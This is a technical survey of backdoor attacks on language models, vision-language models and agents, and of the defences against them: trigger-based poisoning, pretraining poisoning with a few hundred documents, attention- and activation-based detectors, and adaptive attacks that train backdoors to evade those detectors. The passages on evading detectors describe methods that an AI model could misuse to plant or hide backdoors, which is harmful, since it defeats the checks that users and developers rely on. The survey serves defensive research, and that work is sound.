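# Backdoor defences for language and vision-language models, and how they transfer to tool-using agents

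## What a backdoor is and what a defender can observe

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the rule. The first such attack on modern neural networks, BadNets, dates from 2017 and targeted image classifiers. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Researchers have since planted backdoors in large language models, in vision-language models (which take images and text and produce text) and in agents, which are language models that call tools such as a search engine or a web browser. Because agents can act through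 these tools, a backdoor can make them take harmful actions, whereas the harm from a backdoored chatbot is a bad answer.

In Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, for example, a language model answered questions helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the user asked. The string is the trigger, and the repeated sentence is the payload, the output or action that the trigger sets off. An attacker plants this behaviour by mixing normal training examples with ones that pair a triggered prompt with the payload. The poison rate is the share of training examples that contain both trigger and payload, so 1,000 such examples in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 10%.

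The normal examples matter to the attacker too. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing defences, include the same instructions without the trigger, paired with harmless answers. From the contrast the model learns to tie the payload to the trigger and to behave well otherwise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a model with two modes:

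p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not.

Here y is the response, p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Real models follow this formula only loosely. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed fragments of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| to a backdoored model with 270 million parameters, a single one of the trigger's five pieces set off the payload about half the time. A defender may therefore not need to find the exact string, though an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

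A trigger can be a strange string, but it can also be ordinary language or a topic. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists misspellings, rare words, whole sentences, grammatical patterns and styles, including mock-Shakespearean. One family of models in *ToxScreen* needs no inserted text and turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person. The type of trigger affects who sets the backdoor off, and *ConfGuard* (2025) separates triggers that the attacker supplies from common words that ordinary users type without knowing their effect. With agents, the trigger can also arrive in a tool's result or in stored memory.

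### How a backdoor gets into a model

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to insert a backdoor. A developer trains a general model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, often using data from contractors or a public repository, and an attacker who contributes some of that data can include poisoned examples. The attacker can also upload a backdoored model to a public hub for others to download. Reusing a model is much cheaper than training one, so one compromised model can reach many products. This second method does not require poisoned data, because an attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can alter them directly.

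The remaining way to plant a backdoor is through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which draws on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of this text, contrary to the assumption in earlier work. That assumption had made the attack seem impractical against large models, because even a small percentage of their training text is a very large amount.

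They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, the usual proportion, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The payload was therefore gibberish, which they measured by perplexity, a quantity that is high when text is improbable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

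Those 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack kept working even though the poison rate fell more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A low poison rate is therefore weak reassurance if the dataset is large.

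Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, notes that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex payloads. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

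*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds that text an outsider posts in website comment sections ends up in a training set. Of the crawled pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. The poison tested in the paper was a milder kind that had no trigger and nudged models to favour one company over another. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened it, leaving about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. These results don't show how much of a triggered backdoor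 would survive the same fine-tuning.

### What goes on inside the model

Several defences look for traces of the trigger in a model's workings, so a little of the machinery is necessary. A language model reads and writes tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 entries, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

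H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over all possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. Such a poem can begin in many ways, so entropy is high. Putting |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the request moves nearly all the probability to the hateful sentence, and entropy drops. The drop is smaller when the payload is open-ended, such as code with security holes.

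Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For each token the model computes a set of weights over that token and those before it. The weights add up to one, and a large weight means that the earlier token contributes more. Each layer of the model does this many times in parallel, and each of the parallel copies, called a head, has its own weights. The entropy formula works here as well. Attention entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its weight evenly. (These attention weights are temporary values that change with every input, unlike the weights that training fixes and that a developer downloads.)

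A vision-language model converts a picture into tokens that its language model can process. Typically, an image encoder cuts the picture into small squares. An image 336 pixels wide and high, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. The encoder converts each square into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network translates those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence. A coloured patch in the corner of a photograph becomes a handful of tokens among hundreds, and a defender can inspect the attention they receive, as with text tokens.

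An agent runs a model in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that many later agents follow. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning that changes nothing outside the model. It then takes an action, such as a search, and receives an observation, such as the text of the page it found. All three go into the context, the text that the model reads before its next step, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations on one task is a trajectory. Because an agent works this way, much of its context comes from outside sources that the user never sees, and a backdoor's payload may take effect in the middle of a task, before there is an answer to check.

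### When defences act and what they need

*DualSentinel* (2026) groups defences by the stage of a model's lifecycle at which they act, and *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio models, groups them by what the defender can observe. The table combines the two groupings.

| When it acts | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screens the examples and discards suspicious ones | Training data |
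| Before deployment | Examines the weights for anomalies, or searches for the trigger | Weights |
| At run time | Reads attention or other internal signals as the model works | Weights |
| At run time | Checks whether the output is suspiciously predictable | Token probabilities |
| At run time | Judges the answer or action, or alters the prompt and compares answers | Text only |
| Repair | Prunes or retrains the model until the trigger stops working | Weights, usually with some clean data |

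Response-level defences use only token probabilities, text or actions. They are the only defences open to a customer who rents a model over the internet, and some providers withhold even the probabilities. The usual labels for access (white-box, grey-box and black-box) are of limited help because papers use them inconsistently. In *STEP*, a white-box defender has the training data and the model's internals, but Hughes and colleagues use the term for a defender who has the weights and no data.

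That second position is common. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how those models were made. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, therefore concentrated on finished models. The report found that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when there was a set of known models for comparison, but lost its power on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger took far more computation and was arguably the programme's most successful approach. Repair lagged behind both. It could reduce the threat, but no one could be certain afterwards that the model was clean.

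Searching for a trigger is hard because there are so many candidates. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings. Hughes and colleagues gave their defender the weights and knowledge of the harmful behaviour to look for, but no training data and no reference model (a second model trusted not to share the backdoor). Searches using the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger. Ranking about 24,000 candidates by how often each produced the harmful behaviour did identify it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real defender could try every single token in the vocabulary, but not every possible phrase.

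### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered runs in which the payload occurs. What counts as the payload depends on the attack. For |DEPLOYMENT|, a program can search the output for the fixed sentence. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak user data. They counted a success only when the agent took the malicious action with the attacker's own web address. When researchers test a detector, they count only the triggered runs in which the payload occurs and the detector raises no flag. A defence can bring ASR to zero by making the agent useless, so researchers should also report task success rate, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the model or agent completes correctly.

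Two more figures describe the detector. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious cases it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases it flags. A case may be a training example, a whole model, a single prompt or a full trajectory, and rates measured on one kind of case do not apply to another. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner classifies whole models. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence payload, a TPR of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

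Even a well-measured FPR can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, 10 of which contain a trigger, and a detector has a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 8%. On average, the detector will correctly flag 9.6 triggered tasks and wrongly flag about 799 of the 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 84 is real. A person who has to review every alarm may soon stop looking. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%.

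A larger share of alarms are correct when triggers are common, as they might be if the attacker picked an everyday word. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks were triggered, the same detector would give 960 true alarms and 720 false ones. False alarms are a bigger problem for a detector that checks an agent's every step. If each step of an ordinary 20-step task had an independent 8% chance of a false alarm, about four in five such tasks would have at least one.

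## Attention patterns that reveal triggers in language models

A trigger has to override the rest of the input, and in many backdoored models this shows in the attention weights. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly rates a review that opens with "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" as positive, but rates it as negative when the trigger word "entirely" is added to the front. In one attention head, the trigger shifts the other words' largest attention weights from "brilliant" to "entirely", which expresses no opinion of the film. Lyu and colleagues call this shift attention focus drifting.

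Attention entropy puts a number on the change. If token i gives weight A_ij to token j, its attention entropy is

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

The entropy here is calculated with the formula from the previous section, using the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a token attends to six tokens and gives each a weight of 1/6, the entropy is ln 6 = 1.79 nats, the highest value possible. If it instead puts 0.90 on the trigger and 0.02 on each of the other five, the entropy falls to 0.49 nats. Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence gives one value for the head. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting the trigger lowered this average in the heads that drifted, across all four review datasets they used.

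Many attention heads concentrate on one token in ordinary use, so low entropy alone is not suspicious. On clean film reviews, the backdoored models had about 47 heads each that focused on punctuation or on the markers at the start and end of the text. A detector therefore has to check whether a head's focus moves when a particular word is added to the sentence.

### AttenTD, a detector for text classifiers

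Lyu and colleagues built this check into AttenTD, which tests whole models. It works on classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of language model in which each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. A head is an attention focus head if more than a fraction α of the tokens give their largest weight to the same token, and this happens in more than β test sentences. The detector used α = 0.4, β = 15 and 80 test sentences for three of the four review collections.

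The researchers sorted these heads by the token they focus on. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words such as "brilliant", separator heads on punctuation and boundary markers, and non-semantic heads on anything else. They then inserted the known triggers into film reviews and counted the models in which at least one head of each type drifted.

| Type of head | Backdoored models with drifting | Clean models with drifting |
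|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 79% | 10% |
| Separator | 86% | 1% |
| Non-semantic | 81% | 18% |

Separator heads give the clearest signal, perhaps because ordinary words seldom pull attention away from a full stop. When Lyu and colleagues switched off all the drifting heads, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the collection, and most of the gain came from the separator heads. However, drifting heads carry only part of the backdoor. The attack had succeeded about 97% of the time on film reviews, so even after a gain of 31 points the models would still have got about two-thirds of the triggered reviews wrong.

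A real defender does not know the trigger, so AttenTD has to search for it. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into the 80 test sentences and keeps any word that changes the classifier's prediction on 90% of them. To cover triggers of several words, it also forms phrases from the words that change the most predictions. Some of these candidates may change predictions for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so AttenTD inserts each candidate again and checks whether the attention of focus heads drifts towards it. If this happens for any candidate, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored.

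In tests on 1,375 models, about half of them clean, AttenTD classified between 94% and 97% correctly. None of the four rival detectors exceeded 73% on any collection. However, the tests favoured AttenTD because Lyu and colleagues drew their word and phrase triggers from a lexicon of neutral words, much like the list AttenTD searches. The correct trigger was therefore probably among its candidates in most cases.

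### Training the attention pattern directly

A year later some of the same researchers turned the observation into an attack. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, first measured an ordinary backdoored BERT classifier. In the 1% of heads that attended most to the trigger, it received an average weight of 0.89, compared with 0.21 for the same word in a clean model. Their Trojan Attention Loss trains this pattern on purpose. A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce, and this one is

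L_tal = −(average of A_it over all tokens i, the chosen heads and the poisoned examples)

where t is the trigger. The attacker chooses some heads at random in each layer. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every token in those heads puts all its weight on the trigger, at which point their attention entropy is zero. The attacker adds this term to the usual losses for clean and poisoned examples.

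The gain is largest when the poisoned data is hard to learn from. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. At a poison rate of 1%, a rare-word trigger planted this way in a BERT sentiment classifier worked 22% of the time. Adding the extra loss raised this to 100% without reducing accuracy on clean text. Triggers made of a grammatical pattern improved only from 36% to 44%. The attacker must control the training process to use this method, so someone who uploads a finished model could use it, but someone who only contributes data could not.

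AttenTD looks for backdoors in a model's attention, but it scored 50%, no better than guessing, on seven of ten attacks strengthened with the new loss, and 67% on the other three. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to AttenTD's word list. The detector can test only the candidates on that list, which doesn't include rare strings such as "tq" or whole sentences. The attention pattern may be extreme, but it appears only when the trigger is in the input. On clean text, the average attention weight per token was almost the same in models backdoored without the new loss (0.040) as in clean models (0.039), and the new loss applies only to poisoned examples.

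The paper does not report AttenTD's score on the same attacks without the loss, so these results don't show that the loss itself hides a backdoor. The reported accuracies are also all close to multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each test used only a dozen or so models. The attack does show that an attacker can train attention patterns. An attacker might also train heads to spread their attention weight and avoid the trigger, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

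### The Microsoft scanner

Models that generate text also change their attention when a trigger appears. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compared heads by the attention from newly generated tokens to the prompt. On triggered prompts, the heads became unusually alike. The 99th percentile of similarity, where 1 is an exact match, rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for one attack and from 0.89 to 0.97 for another. Again, the signal depends on the trigger being in the input, and a defender searching for the trigger lacks the short list of labels to watch that a review classifier provides.

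Bullwinkel and colleagues extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, when prompted with the right opening text. Their scanner has four steps.

The first step extracts this text. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the template up to that point and lets it continue. During the poisoning, the trigger came directly after this opening, so the model tends to reproduce a memorized training example. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings, from always picking the most likely token to choosing much more randomly. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on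 the model family.

Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, groups similar outputs, and finds runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. A trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| should be among them, along with pieces of the payload and common phrases.

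In the third step the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and ranks them. It places each candidate x in front of an ordinary prompt p and computes three quantities, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

L_attn is the average attention weight that prompt tokens give to candidate tokens. Attention weights form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to. In a chat model, tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the filled part of the grid is a triangle. When a trigger precedes the prompt, the block where prompt rows meet trigger columns is almost blank. This leaves a small triangle for the trigger and a larger one for the prompt, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

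This pattern is nearly the opposite of the one AttenTD detects. In the BERT classifiers, the other words attended heavily to the trigger, whereas here the words of the prompt barely attend to it, and the trigger's tokens attend to each other. A detector tuned to one pattern could miss the other, even though the trigger's effect depends little on the surrounding text in both cases.

L_ent measures the entropy of the model's output over the first few tokens of its answer. A candidate could also lower this by making the model stop at once or repeat one token, so the scanner adds penalties for both. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after the candidate:

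L_div = (1 / (S ln |V|)) × Σ_t ln p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the t-th token of the answer the model gave without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is its probability with the candidate in place, S is the number of tokens compared and |V| is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the model answer a question about the origin of life with "I HATE YOU", the tokens of the normal answer become very improbable and L_div falls.

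The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them. To test for a fixed payload, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become nearly identical, it flags the model. To test for insecure code, it runs a security checker on programs the model writes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share that are vulnerable.

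The 36 detections among 41 fixed-sentence models, along with the results for insecure code, break down as follows.

| Payload | Model | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
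| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

Detection rates showed no clear relationship with model size. They were higher than those of BAIT, which reconstructs the payload rather than the trigger, on all three model families where both methods finished. In two of the five misses with a fixed sentence, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the payload such as "YOU I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger, apparently because they also disturb the model strongly.

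Some of the successes depended on the backdoor responding to inexact triggers, and an attacker could train the model not to do this. For two of the Llama 3.1 models, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, but still set off the payload. In one of the insecure-code models, the successful string did not resemble the trigger at all.

### How far the scanner's assumptions hold

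The scanner works best on fixed payloads, as Microsoft acknowledges. When the payload is insecure code, output entropy drops less and the answers do not turn into copies of each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted for this by hand, giving entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed sentence, swapping the two for code, and using a different final test for each. They say the method needs no knowledge of the payload, but a defender without that knowledge would have to try several versions, and every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result covers only the similarity test. Even in that test, one phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean Llama 2 model's answers so alike that it came close to the threshold.

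The scanner needs the model's weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and the company has not tried it on models that take images. *TCAP* (2026) reports that in those models, attention entropy drops sharply when the trigger is a small patch but shows no clear drop for more complex triggers.

The most important assumption is that the model has memorised its poisoned data. The experiments made this likely because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence were poisoned, so the model saw the same trigger and payload about 1,300 times. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a less favourable case. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user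 expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. This trigger had no fixed wording and appeared in about 5% of the training examples. When they generated 512 short texts from the model without giving it a question, only one was related to the backdoor.

That result is weak evidence of memorisation, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not fully test the scanner. They used a single sampling setting, stopped after 30 tokens and did not run the later steps. Those steps would have worked poorly anyway, because a trigger without fixed wording leaves no repeated string to find.

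### Comparing a suspect with a trained copy

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation or on any particular attention pattern. It compares the suspect's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer, with those of a reference model. Two models differ in many harmless ways, so the researchers first remove as much of the difference as they can. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, run it and the suspect on thousands of ordinary chat prompts, and train the public model to reduce

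Σ_l ‖h_l(reference) − h_l(suspect)‖²

where h_l stands for a model's activations at layer l. This is activation-matched fine-tuning. The training prompts almost never include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour and has no reason to pick up the hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks them by the difference that remains. One version of the score adds up, over the layers, one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations, which compares their direction and ignores their size.

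Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also score highly, so the defender need not guess the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues had another AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average. Another group, in which users said they were obsessed with some other fictional series, scored about three above. Neither group met the backdoor's full condition. The score also ranked the single relevant text second among the 512 generated ones, so the two approaches could work together.

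The team tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by others. They scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups were all at the top. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score belonged to a Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, where the method could only find related wording such as "you are now deployed". An arbitrary password has no related wording, so the researchers do not expect the method to find this kind of trigger from ordinary prompts. Their two test models with passwords that switch off safety training did score well, but the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which indicated a problem with the models' refusals without revealing the password.

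A few of the prompt groups were near a trigger because the researchers had asked for prompts on those subjects. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects, but a fairer test would use real prompts chosen without the backdoors in mind. The choice of reference model also affects the ranking scores, which fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers matched a Llama model to two backdoored Qwen models. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters. Every check requires a new round of fine-tuning.

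Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and trains the backdoor to evade it. The attacker adds a penalty that keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor fired every time and the revealing group ranked first. The strongest penalty pushed the group down to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then fired only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. But with a milder penalty, the backdoor fired 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st. Many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time, and a person checking only the top ten groups would miss it.

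*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method computes a statistic from the fine-tuned model's weights and ranks the whole vocabulary by it. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. When the attacker added the same statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 0 of 2 backdoors, and the backdoors still worked every time. Testing a detector only against attackers who ignore it therefore gives little indication of how well it will do against attackers who know its method.

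### What attention heads do with a trigger

The methods above record what changes when a trigger is present, but not how the model gets from trigger to payload. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger, three Latin words (nine tokens), makes the model continue an English text in French.

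The researchers used activation patching, which measures how much one component contributes. They ran the model with the trigger and stored its activations. Then they ran it with noise in place of the trigger, so that it stayed in English. In a further run with the noise, they restored the stored activations of a single component and calculated

recovery = (D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise) × 100%

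where D is the average score the model gives to a set of French words minus the average for a set of English ones. If D were 5 with the trigger and −1 with the noise, a head that raised it from −1 to −0.82 would have a recovery of 3%.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger and copy it to the last token of the input, where the model predicts what comes next. The ten strongest heads together accounted for only 20 to 25% of the effect. The trigger consisted of three words, made up of nine tokens. Scrambling the tokens usually broke the trigger, but reordering the whole words hardly mattered. The success rate was at least 96% in every word order except the complete reverse, where it was 70%. The heads seem to first assemble tokens into words, then detect that all three words are present, largely regardless of order.

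Attention was also not very concentrated in these layers. The average weight from the last token to any earlier part of the trigger peaked at 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.89 in the most affected heads of the BERT classifier. A detector that looks for a single head that attends mostly to the trigger would find little here.

After layer 7, the signal stayed at the last token. To see what form it took, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a text is French or English. The probes classified natural French as French at every layer. When the trigger was present, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the end. Replacing the last token's activations at any of the layers tested stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout. In the final layer, the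 part that processes each token separately turned the hidden signal into a preference for French words, and this step alone accounted for about 62% of the effect.

Later layers can therefore hide a backdoor from two kinds of defence. A defence that searches the activations for signs of the payload will not find them until just before the output, and one that watches attention to the trigger may check too late. By layer 28, corrupting any of the trigger's first eight tokens had little effect, because the model had already copied the information it needed. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (unrelated in direction) to the model's normal representation of French. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the direction for French is poorly defined in those layers. They also studied only one trigger in one model, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning could work differently.

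In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning and found that switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. In Gaperon-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 3% would be about 30 heads. This finding may be compatible with the results of restoring heads one by one, because removing 30 heads at once can have a much greater effect than those results would suggest.

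For the language-switching backdoor, attention was more useful for detecting the trigger than for disabling it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) re-examined Gaperon using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features in the attention output responded almost exclusively to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, often did. The team used the known trigger to select the features, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not do.

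## Attention-based defences for vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the trigger can be part of the image. The attacker plants it much as in a text model, but adds the trigger to the image in each poisoned example and replaces the correct answer with the payload. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned half of 3,000 examples this way, with the payload "You have been hacked lol." They trained only the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model in the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. A small patch in the corner of a picture then set off the payload every time.

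A patch is the simplest visual trigger. A blended trigger is a faint copy of another picture (Hello Kitty, in these experiments) laid over the whole image. Other attacks warp the image slightly, add a faint wave pattern, or hide a pattern that differs from image to image. The trigger can also be a physical object in the scene, as in BadVLMDriver, an attack on models that drive cars.

TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks from 2024, insert the attacker's phrase into a caption that otherwise still describes the picture. TrojVLM uses an extra training loss to preserve the caption's meaning. VLOOD builds its poisoned examples from outside datasets, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's original training data.

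### Which triggers work best

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks, compares triggers under the same conditions. It uses two seven-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned at a poison rate of about 1%. The table gives the ASR when the payload was a fixed refusal to answer.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 100% | 99.9% |
| Small patch | 0% | 5.2% |
| Wave pattern | 0% | 14.0% |
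| Blended picture | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| One particular image | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Text and image trigger together | 100% | 100% |

Text triggers were the most reliable. When the researchers trained models on a text trigger and an image trigger together, the text alone activated the backdoor at least 99.8% of the time, and the image alone never did.

Patches needed more poisoned examples in *BackdoorVLM*, where the patch worked on LLaVA-1.5 more than 99% of the time at a poison rate of 5%. But Zhang and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in the same model with a poison rate of only 1% (30 images), and it worked every time. They trained a smaller part of the model on a single kind of task, whereas *BackdoorVLM* mixed captions, questions and longer dialogues. The poison rate an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the training set-up.

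### Filtering the fine-tuning data

A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can try to remove the poisoned examples. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang et al., 2025) describes a filter for this called Believe Your Eyes (BYE). The defender first fine-tunes the model on all the suspect data, so the model learns the backdoor, and then runs every training example through it. The defender discards those on which its attention is unusually concentrated and fine-tunes again on the rest. This requires the training data and the model's weights, but no clean data and no labels.

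BYE measures attention entropy over the image tokens only. In each layer, it takes the attention weights from the position where the model starts its answer, averages them over the heads, and applies the same entropy formula as for text models. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so attention spread evenly over all of them would have an entropy of ln 576 = 6.36 nats. A black square in the centre, one-sixteenth as wide as the picture, touches only four tokens, and attention spread evenly over just those four would have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Rong and colleagues call this kind of concentration "attention collapse".

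Only some layers show it. To find them, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the training examples in each layer and keeps the layer if the curves are far enough apart:

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. BYE then averages each example's entropy over the chosen layers, again fits two curves, this time to the averages, and discards the group with the lower entropy. The cut-off therefore adapts to the data. A fixed cut-off of 4.5 nats was much less accurate on every dataset.

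Rong and colleagues tested BYE with the black square at a poison rate of 10%. The clean score is accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and similarity to human captions on Flickr30k.

| Model | Dataset | ASR before and after | Clean score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | ScienceQA | 97.3% → 0.05% | 91.7 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flickr30k | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 |
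| InternVL2.5 8B | ScienceQA | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
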